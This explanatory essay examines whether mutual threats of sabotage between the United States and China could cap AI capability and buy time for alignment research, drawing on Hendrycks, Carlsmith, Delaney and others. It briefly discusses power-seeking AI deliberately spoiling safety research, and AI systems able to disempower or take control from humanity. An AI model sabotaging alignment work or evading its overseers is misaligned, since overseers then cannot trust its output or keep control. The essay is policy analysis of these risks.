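# Mutual Sabotage Threats as a Ceiling on AI Development, and the Time They Might Buy for Alignment

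## What is a sabotage-enforced ceiling, and why does it matter for alignment?

A sabotage-enforced ceiling is a level of AI capability that states stay below because they expect rivals to disable any project that goes past it. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which coined the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a deterrence regime in which rivals answer a state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about national security, but other people have since taken an interest in the idea because a long standoff below the ceiling might leave time to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

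In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI far more intelligent than people: the other side builds it first, the race sets off a war, or people lose control of the AI. Threats of sabotage could make it harder for either side to build it first and, by slowing everyone down, could make loss of control less likely, but they could also cause a war.

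### The alignment window

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, and to keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. An alignment failure in a weak system is a nuisance, but a misaligned system that can outmanoeuvre its overseers could permanently take control from humanity.

*AI for AI safety* (2025) gives the most useful account of how time bears on this problem. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote it in a personal capacity. The essay builds on a deliberately simple model from an earlier essay in the same series. The model places AI capability on a single scale. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier within the range.

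Three "security factors" decide whether that happens. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and it extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when safety requires it. Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave partly coated in toxic slime. A heat lamp melts the slime (safety progress), a weak flashlight shows where it is (risk evaluation), and restraint means standing still until the lamp has melted it. A threat of sabotage can provide only restraint, not safety progress.

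A pause in AI development is worth more if AI can help with safety work during it. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that matter here. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do part of the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems then do more of that research and do it better. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this loop are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are already safe to use to improve the three security factors. Those improvements make it safe to use stronger systems, which can contribute more. If only the capabilities loop benefits from AI labour, it will probably push the frontier out of the safety range before human researchers can catch up. The safety loop therefore has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

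Carlsmith puts automated alignment research first among the kinds of work in the safety loop. In this research, AI systems propose and criticise ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. He counts oversight and monitoring of AI systems as part of alignment research, but lists efforts to harden the wider world separately, along with forecasting and help with negotiating and verifying agreements.

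If people can hold back AI development for only a limited time, Carlsmith thinks they should do so in a zone he calls the "sweet spot". This corresponds to the alignment window, the period when AI is capable enough to speed up alignment research but not yet able to cause a catastrophe its overseers cannot prevent. His first condition is that frontier systems could radically improve the security factors, provided people can get that work out of them. His second is that those systems cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. An AI with bad aims can still meet the second condition, so long as it has no workable way to disempower humanity. Because this condition depends on countermeasures, better ones widen the window.

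Carlsmith tentatively favours pausing during the window, because AI can contribute less before it opens, and a pause after it closes means working alongside systems that could take over. But the amount of restraint available may not be fixed, since early practice at slowing down could make later slowdowns easier. He also grants that people who race towards dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last second deserve the scepticism they get.

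Carlsmith calls the range above the window the "spicy zone". AI systems there could disempower humanity, and people depend on them choosing not to. AI systems can still do safety work in this zone, but only if people have already made enough progress on shaping the systems' motivations. Within the zone, the danger grows as the routes to a takeover multiply and as fewer systems need to cooperate to carry one out. Carlsmith doubts that limits on what AI can do will suffice all the way up to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Anyone who intends to build superintelligence will therefore have to leave the window at some point, so it matters how much they learn before they do.

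The window may not exist, because AI capable enough to transform alignment research might already be capable enough to take over. If it does exist, it might be so narrow that, at the speed AI is moving, developers pass through it before they can use it. Even a wide enough window might be useless, because people may not be able to get good alignment work out of the systems. Carlsmith worries that people may be unable to tell good work from bad, and that power-seeking AI may deliberately spoil safety research in particular. Of these three problems, a ceiling helps only with the speed.

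Some people would use the time to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, held in early 2024 that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They would enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people. On that view, a long halt is still valuable, but the AI systems under the ceiling are irrelevant to solving alignment.

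A reader commented that the essay's model has one frontier and one safety range, while different actors have different ones and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that his earlier essay acknowledges this and that he chose simplicity. That is reasonable for a toy model, but the problem matters more once states are involved. Of two states at the same level of capability, one may have the countermeasures that keep its window open while the other does not.

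### Who or what does the restraining

People can hold AI back for very different reasons. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes restraint that one actor exercises alone from restraint that arises between several. The second kind needs dividing further here, because an agreement between states works very differently from a fear of attack.

A company or country can restrain its own AI development without anyone else's consent. If it is ahead, it can "burn" its lead, using its margin to work on safety without falling behind, but this gives it only as much time as the lead provides. It can also drop out of the race, accept that it will fall behind, and perhaps keep publishing safety research for others to use, but the developers who stay in the race will go on creating the risk.

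**States can agree on restraint** through treaties and inspections. Such agreements are not necessarily hopeless, because an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith shows this with some illustrative numbers. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you do better by racing too, because you get a lower risk and a world order you prefer. If the rival is holding back, the better choice depends on how you value the outcomes. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world led by your side has a value of 1, and a world in which neither side dominates has a value of *s*. Racing is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × *s*, so holding back is better whenever *s* is above about 0.56. In that case, both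 sides racing and both sides holding back are each stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects of its rival.

The payoffs are different for a government that does not believe the extinction risk is real. Racing while its rival waits is worth 1 to it, and waiting is worth only *s*, so it races. Carlsmith recognises this case, in which at least one player races whatever the others do and would not even want a general slowdown.

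Fear of sabotage can restrain even a government whose leaders dismiss the idea of misaligned AI, because they may still believe that a rival will wreck their data centres. Under the ceiling, no state has decided that AI development ought to stop, and each would go further if it thought it could get away with it. In that sense this restraint is involuntary, unlike the other two kinds.

Real arrangements will mix these. A company may obey a domestic safety law reluctantly, even though its government wants the law. Carlsmith also expects that a treaty might need the threat of attack behind it in case cooperation breaks down, and he mentions that approved data centres could be built where other parties could strike them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think deterrence might instead come first. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without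 a robust way to detect and stop violations, and they think deterrence is how states might come to build one.

At a glance, the sabotage regime strikes Carlsmith as "dangerously unstable", in part because it depends on countries failing to develop good defences. But he thinks it has the serious advantage that it could emerge fairly organically from existing rivalries, with less need for coordination from above.

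### The argument in four steps

Put together, the alignment window and the ceiling give the following argument:

1. Rival states threaten to sabotage any AI project that is heading for decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough to let its owner overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones.
2. Because they fear this, all states keep their projects below decisive capability.
3. The alignment window therefore lasts longer than it would in an open race.
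4. During the extra time, people use existing AI labour, the research work of systems they have already built, to make progress on alignment.

Hendrycks and colleagues assert that the threat of sabotage exists and leads to restraint, and they expect a delay to superintelligence. They do not claim that AI systems would spend the delay on alignment research. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja hoped for "some years" in which states could use diplomacy to move to a more verifiably stable deterrence regime. They worry about loss of control, but treat it as a reason to deter reckless projects.

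Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), explicitly ties the delay to alignment. He values a successful MAIM outcome as the probability of solving alignment, given the additional time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. He assumes that the two countries have negotiated a long joint slowdown, so agreement has already replaced fear of sabotage. His formula does not specify who does the alignment research. The idea that AI systems might do it comes from Carlsmith, who regards room for alignment research, including automated research, as the key goal of restraint. He adds that even if AI systems do nearly all of this work, it still matters how long they have.

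The delay is less closely tied to the alignment window than the numbered list implies. Decisive capability depends on the balance between states, whereas the top of the window depends on the balance between AI systems and the people overseeing them, so the two thresholds may not coincide. If the ceiling is well above the window, states could spend years in the spicy zone, successfully deterring one another while each remains vulnerable to its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors. They consider it a plausible route both to dominance and to loss of control, so a ceiling at that point would at least address both dangers.

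The inference from extra time to more alignment research is weaker still. A government that holds back only because it fears attack has no new reason to care about alignment. It might use its AI systems for cyber defence, or to get as close to the ceiling as it dares. Carlsmith lists "inadequate investment" among his worries, and it seems a larger worry here than under a treaty that states had signed for the sake of safety. He also notes that using AI labour to improve cybersecurity against rogue AI could make it harder for states to disrupt one another's projects by cyberattack, which the milder forms of MAIM rely on. Some of the safety work done under the ceiling could therefore weaken it, or leave only the more violent means of enforcement.

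### The same threats can end in an attack

The counter-argument is that states will make these threats, but restraint is not the likely result. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, and that delay is a weak deterrent to a state that believes world dominance or its own survival is at stake. To make the threat strong enough, rivals would have to extend it to targets outside the AI project, perhaps as far as general hostilities, which would raise the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

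Fear can also lead to war even if no threat has failed. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead and both believe they would win a war. A state that thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent, even mistakenly, may be quick to use force in a crisis. It might launch a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. In the worst scenario Delaney considers, a war that began with MAIM becomes nuclear.

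Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that clear warnings and graduated responses make a miscalculation less likely. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Their comparison is reasonable, since the alternative to a standoff may well be an unregulated race, which has its own risk of war. But the reply gives less support to the alignment argument, which needs the standoff to last. If the chance of a major attack were, hypothetically, 5% a year, it would be about 23% over five years of alignment research.

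## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to hold every state back?

A government that watches a rival build superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, including countries that had no part in building it. The March 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues is based on these two threats. Either one puts a state's survival at risk, so they expect major powers to disable a threatening project rather than wait to see which outcome occurs.

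They also distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overpower even its nuclear-armed rivals, while a state with "subnuclear dominance" would have the advantage only in conflicts short of nuclear war. A government might risk a war to prevent a rival's strategic monopoly but tolerate its subnuclear dominance.

### From motive to stalemate

States must also be able to act on their fear, and frontier AI projects are large targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from its effort to stay ahead.

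The proposal arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage of the project.
3. Open cyberattack.
4. Physical strikes on the project's facilities.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

According to David Abecassis of MIRI, the ladder gives the target chances to back down and suits an attacker who does not know whether the milder measures will be enough.

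The main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks expects it would take months, long enough for rivals to detect and disrupt it. The line is drawn there because a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what it would mean to do a decade of research in a year or a month. If research went ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of progress at today's rate, unless the follower started a recursion of its own.

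A state considering a recursion therefore has to assume that rivals will sabotage it before it finishes. If its leaders believe that, they have much less reason to try. Every capable state is both a possible builder and a possible saboteur, so the same reasoning should restrain all of them, and in its minimal form the arrangement needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position. They predict a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence".

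*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the postponement as temporary. It ends with the prospect of a slow recursion, in which AI helps build its successors under multilateral supervision. States could end the standoff by doing together, and gradually, what would bring sabotage on any state that tried it alone. Before the supervised recursion began, people would need to know how to keep each new generation of AI under control, and the alignment argument is that they could use the delay to learn how.

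### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM is a play on MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAD, neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still launch a devastating one in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make the threat of retaliation effective. They found four missing from MAIM and the other three in doubt.

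| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The position under MAIM | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The red line, a nuclear attack, is clear | AI advances gradually, with no unmistakable event | Missing |
| Everyone can see an attack coming | States may hide projects, or misjudge the ones they see | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace | Missing |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows what an AI-enabled attack could destroy | Unclear |
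| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the target may rebuild | Unclear |
| States rarely lose control of the weapons | Developers may lose control of advanced AI | Unclear |
| Both sides understand all this | Few governments think in these terms yet | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that this is the wrong test. MAD works by retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project when it sees an imminent threat, before any attack. The state therefore does not have to survive a first strike. Its threat also works even if nobody can trace the sabotage, because the prospect of failure deters the builder.

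That answers the fourth row and most of the third, which was about tracing attacks made with AI rather than sabotage of AI projects. The sixth row arguably helps MAIM, since fear that a rival will lose control is one of the motives for sabotage. But the reply makes the fifth row more important, because if the whole threat is that the project will fail, the threat depends heavily on whether sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that states can use early escalations to show a rival it has crossed a line, but it is hard to see how the rival would learn whose line it crossed if the attack is anonymous.

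They offer a different comparison, with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It fits better in one respect, because the aim there is to prevent a capability rather than its use. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both do, and they would be sabotaging each other's most valued projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Fear of nuclear retaliation might therefore deter states from sabotage.

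*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that it is also harder to stop a state from developing a capability than from using it. A state can hardly make a clear threat about a future AI system that it cannot picture and has no reliable way to recognize. If everyone agrees that the system would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be big enough to deter a rival from building it. Lonergan acknowledges that threats to the energy, buildings and chips that AI depends on could affect a rival's calculations.

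The question of how big a threat would have to be lends itself to some simple mathematics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case as follows. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. If waiting is worth zero, because it preserves the status quo, a state breaks even on striking when

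*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

It strikes only if winning is worth more than that. A secure arsenal makes *π* tiny and *D* huge, so practically no prize is large enough to justify a strike. The paper finds no such protection in a race to build AGI, meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board. Waiting no longer ensures the follower's survival, because a leader who succeeds dominates it completely and leaves nobody able to strike back. If the leader's AI turns out to be misaligned, the follower is ruined too.

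MAIM tries to restore the missing threat, and the same formula shows roughly what that would take. Let *π* now be the chance that a project survives sabotage, and *D* any punishment that rivals inflict on top of stopping it. Suppose winning is worth 100 times the project's cost, *I*. With no extra punishment, the break-even value of winning is *I*/*π*, so sabotage deters only if the project has less than a 1% chance of surviving. If the chance is 50%, rivals must add a punishment worth 98 times the project's cost, which is almost as much as the prize. These numbers are invented and assume a government that does not mind risk; a cautious one would need less deterring. Still, the example shows why deterrence depends so much on whether sabotage reliably stops a project, and why the upper rungs of the escalation ladder are tempting if it does not.

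Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and other states would infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Comparisons with MAD can only go so far, because a deterrent may work without resembling nuclear weapons. Abecassis offers a more general test, drawn from the literature on deterrence. He lists seven conditions:

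1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It credibly has the capability to carry out its threat.
5. It credibly has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the deterred state stands to gain.
7. The deterred state responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

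He illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China cannot invade without a large military attack, which would be hard to miss, so the first two conditions hold almost automatically and the debate is about the other five. With AI, all seven are in dispute. For example, a general improvement in programming ability may also improve a system's ability to do AI research, so a developer could come close to the red line without aiming for it.

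The Taiwan case also suggests that the third condition should not be read too strictly, since the United States deliberately leaves its response ambiguous. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point about cyberattacks on the American power grid. No rival has taken the grid down, although the United States has never said exactly what would bring a military response. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, but it counts against the idea that only a precise line can deter.

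The seventh condition requires only that leaders weigh consequences at all. Abecassis thinks ordinary risk aversion could help MAIM, because a government might give up a project with a high expected value if it was nearly certain to lose a vast investment. But he also thinks the novelty of superintelligence could make leaders reckless, and that private development gives governments a reason to do nothing, since any intervention might hurt their own companies' chances.

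### A prediction and a recommendation

People arguing about MAIM often have different claims in mind. Delaney separates a descriptive claim from a normative one. The descriptive claim is that threats or acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that the safest of the likely paths is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both, though they present the attacks as something they expect from states rather than something they recommend.

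A reader who defended the paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article admitted that it could have separated its description from its recommendation more clearly. According to the reader, the paper describes states as able to cripple one another's AI projects and having reasons to, and recommends that they preserve this mutual vulnerability even as the technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep computing power centralised or by not fortifying their data centres.

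Someone can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a policy for an American government that takes this position. It would commit to massive retaliation against sabotage, harden the data centres and make it difficult for China to judge how far American AI has got. They call this risky, but it would keep a decisive American victory possible, and they are not sure it is riskier than a badly coordinated standoff.

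The alignment argument depends on which version is right. If the standoff holds by itself, the delay comes whether or not anyone wants it. If governments have to maintain it, they must choose to leave their own most valuable projects open to attack, which is a lot to ask of leaders who may not care about alignment.

### Delaney's 25%

Delaney has put numbers on the descriptive version. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. His estimate has three parts:

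1. There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, there is about a 60% chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If both of those hold, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication is valid without that assumption because each figure is conditional on the ones before it.

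The first two figures together imply a 42% chance that China carries out sabotage serious enough to cause a six-month delay. This is made up of about a 25% chance that the sabotage happens and the United States backs down, and a 17% chance that it happens and the United States does not. So on Delaney's numbers, serious sabotage would lead to restraint about 60% of the time and to continued racing or a wider conflict about 40% of the time.

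He gives reasons on both sides for the second figure. China would not trust the United States to respect Chinese sovereignty once nothing could stop the United States from violating it. The United States might try to reassure China, perhaps by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but it is hard to bind a state that will soon be free of all outside pressure. But China would also fear retaliation, especially for physical attacks on American soil, and a strike on a rival's civilian AI project is far outside what governments now regard as acceptable.

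On the third figure, Delaney thinks that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China would probably agree to slow down too. The ceiling depends on China's agreement, because if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be more likely to escalate than to stop. Hawks might also prevail in Washington, or American leaders might dismiss the threats as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

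Delaney's 25% is an imperfect estimate of the probability of a lasting ceiling. His second premise requires actual attacks, whereas the ceiling is supposed to work mainly through fear of them. He recognises that the United States might not race visibly if it expected to lose the confrontation, but his calculation leaves out that kind of success. It also leaves out sabotage by Russia and sabotage of a Chinese project. These omissions make 25% too low. On the other hand, six months is a short time for alignment research, and Delaney treats whether a standoff would survive for years as a separate question. Like any such estimate, the figure is one informed person's judgement, useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

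### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The other premises depend on the first. If China expects its nuclear weapons to protect it whatever the United States builds, it has much less reason to run the risks of sabotage. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the case for scepticism, arguing that AI can bring total dominance only if it destroys rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one.

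A state could try to prevent retaliation by finding and destroying every enemy weapon at once, disabling the networks through which leaders order a launch, or building defences good enough to stop any remaining missiles. AI might help with each. It is already good at searching large amounts of data for patterns, which could make it much easier to find missile launchers that move by road.

Submarines are harder to find because the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine makes very little noise. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one has probably failed. If a country had ten submarines at sea and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of finding each, the attacker would have only about a 60% chance of finding all ten.

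Defenders can also respond, often cheaply, with decoys and other ways of sowing doubt. And an attacker can never test a first strike on the real target, so a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons relying on a system that had never been used for that purpose. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb, and that technological superiority did not bring it victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's suggestion that AI may help military deception more than detection, which would make weapons harder to find and help preserve nuclear deterrence.

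Hendrycks and Khoja most fear a state that can invent and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, and they put less weight on any particular weapon. Winter-Levy accepts that rivals could be vulnerable for a time if AI improves a state's capabilities faster than they can adapt their forces, and that outsiders might not notice a sudden improvement in intelligence analysis. But he expects military planning, testing and bureaucracy to slow even a state whose technology changes overnight.

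The sceptics make the stronger case about what early superintelligence could do to a careful nuclear power. That does not settle what China would do, because Delaney's premise is about what Chinese leaders expect. Doubt about whether a first strike would succeed would make an American president hesitate, but it would reassure Chinese leaders less, since they might think success unlikely and still refuse to risk their country's survival. They might also fail to see the danger at all. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

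### Is China far enough behind to have a motive?

Like nuclear weapons, a small gap in AI could reassure a state that is behind. A lead is dangerous to a rival only if it is large, and China could keep the American lead small by stealing models, by distillation (training its own models on the output of stronger ones) or by copying advances soon after they appear. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in early 2025 and thought that it could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

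The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months.

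Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but both scores were too close to the maximum to reveal much difference. On an unpublished programming test, it scored 44% against 78%. DeepSeek's model was 460 points behind on CAISI's overall scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times as high. CAISI is an American government body with an interest in the answer. Its figure still deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, because it fixed its set of tests in advance and developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have never seen.

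The same thing happened in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, and pointed to its results in one kind of programming. Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot claimed the model was comparable to the best American ones. But British and American government testers found a large gap in hacking ability, which is much closer to what a rival's military would worry about. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

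By late October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was within three points of the top American model on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. In early December, after new American releases, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, though it had taken only 93 days to match an earlier American one. Because the lead can quadruple in six weeks, its size at any one time is a poor guide to the long-term balance. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

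Together, these figures suggest that China is usually about three to nine months behind, with no clear trend towards parity or a runaway American lead. But they cover only released models, and a government worried about decisive capability would care more about the systems that a rival's companies have not released.

If AI keeps advancing at a pace that rivals can follow, a lag of this size gives China little reason to attack American data centres. Defenders of MAIM agree, and the reader who replied to Wildeford and Delaney wrote that a small gap weakens the incentive for sabotage if states can be confident that it will stay small. A recursion would take away that confidence, because a lag of the same few months could then mean a much larger difference in ability. China also has less computing power, so even a stolen copy of the best American model might not let it keep up.

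The same reader counted model theft as arguably a form of sabotage, since it also narrows the gap between states. But sabotage might buy time for alignment by slowing the leading project, while theft leaves that project running and brings a second country up to the same level. If China relied on stealing or copying American models, it would have a reason to let American research continue. If fast following works, it may therefore keep the balance of power without buying any time. Measures that stop fast following, such as better security or the crackdown on distillation, make sabotage more attractive by comparison.

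A small gap also does not reduce the other threat the proposal began with, loss of control. If an American company loses control of a superintelligent system, having one nearly as good will not help China, and a nuclear arsenal may not deter an AI the way it deters a government. A Chinese leadership that took this danger seriously would have a motive for sabotage however small the gap, even if there were none.

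## How much alignment research could be done under the ceiling?

How much alignment research could be done under the ceiling depends first on where the ceiling is relative to the alignment window. The window opens at one level of capability, the lower mark, and closes at a higher level, the upper mark.

If the ceiling is below the lower mark, states hold back before AI can help much with alignment research. Human researchers get more time, but the restraint has ended by the time AI can help much. If the ceiling is above the upper mark, AI systems can overpower people before any rival steps in, so the threat of sabotage does not protect against them. Only a ceiling between the marks lets researchers use helpful AI while holding off dangerous AI.

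The ceiling's exact height within the window also matters. AI labour is better near the top, but there a small error in judging a system's abilities could take everyone past the window. Carlsmith suggests that AI may be able to help states coordinate before it can do much for alignment, so a standoff that sets the ceiling too low for alignment research could still allow AI that helps governments negotiate.

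Rivals will set the ceiling according to what threatens them, so it would be partly luck if it fell inside the window. There is some reason to think the window exists. In a follow-up essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith says he expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. If he is right, somebody would probably have AI that could do this research for at least some time before control was lost.

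### A toy model of the window

The numbers in this model are invented to illustrate how the length of the window relates to the amount of research done in it.

Suppose AI would take 12 months to get from the lower mark to the upper one in an open race. Some experts think there is no more time than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If sabotage halves the rate of progress, the 12 months become 24. In general, if progress runs at a fraction *r* of its open-race speed, the window lasts 12/*r* months.

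A ceiling that holds firm would stop progress partway through the window, and the window would stay open until the ceiling fails. Suppose the ceiling has a constant failure rate of 0.2 a year. The chance that it still holds after *t* years is *e*^(−0.2*t*). It lasts 1/0.2 = 5 years on average, but the median is (ln 2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years, because a few very long standoffs pull up the average.

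The ceiling's average lifespan is a poor guide for planning research, because the ceiling has an 18% chance of failing within the first year and only a 37% chance of lasting five. A research programme that produced nothing useful until its fifth year would probably run out of time.

A constant failure rate is also a simplifying assumption. The real rate might rise as cheaper methods let smaller projects exceed the ceiling, or fall as governments got used to the standoff. The time available also depends on how the ceiling fails. Hendrycks and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up as an example of what an intelligence recursion might achieve. If the ceiling failed because someone started a recursion at that speed, six months remaining in the window would shrink to about 18 days.

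Extra months are not the same thing as extra research, because AI researchers need chips, and so do the projects that rivals want to stop. Let *a* be the fraction of alignment labour that survives the sabotage. The work done in the window, counted in months of work at the open-race rate, is then

12 × *a* / *r*.

With progress at half speed, the results are as follows:

| Alignment labour that survives | Length of the window | Work done | Change from an open race |
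|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 months | 24 months' worth | +12 |
| 75% | 24 months | 18 months' worth | +6 |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months' worth | 0 |
| 40% | 24 months | 9.6 months' worth | −2.4 |

If sabotage halves the speed of all AI research, a year of work takes two, and AIs complete no more alignment research in that time than they would have in one year. They complete more only if sabotage slows alignment research less than capabilities research. Human researchers still get an extra year to think and check results, which has some value even if their machines run at half capacity.

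If fear of sabotage is enough to maintain the ceiling, this loss doesn't occur, because nobody attacks anything. A five-year standoff then provides five years of AI labour. If rivals attacked so often to enforce the ceiling that alignment projects lost a quarter of their computing power, the same standoff would provide the equivalent of 3.75 years. A ceiling that needed that much enforcement would probably also fail sooner.

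Covert sabotage could also mislead alignment researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states might quietly interfere with a rival's training so that the finished model is disappointing. They note that training results are hard to predict even without interference, so developers may not notice. An alignment researcher who studied such a model could mistake the effects of sabotage for a discovery about how AI behaves.

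### What existing AI labour can do

The value of the time also depends on how much research AI can already do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how the company's own researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

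OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI agents. Each day, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, eleven times as much as before. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

Some of the improvement in these figures may come from choosing tasks better, because researchers decide which tasks to delegate and the mix changed between March and October. Running time measures activity, including work that nobody ends up using. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's September figures left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People had also stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

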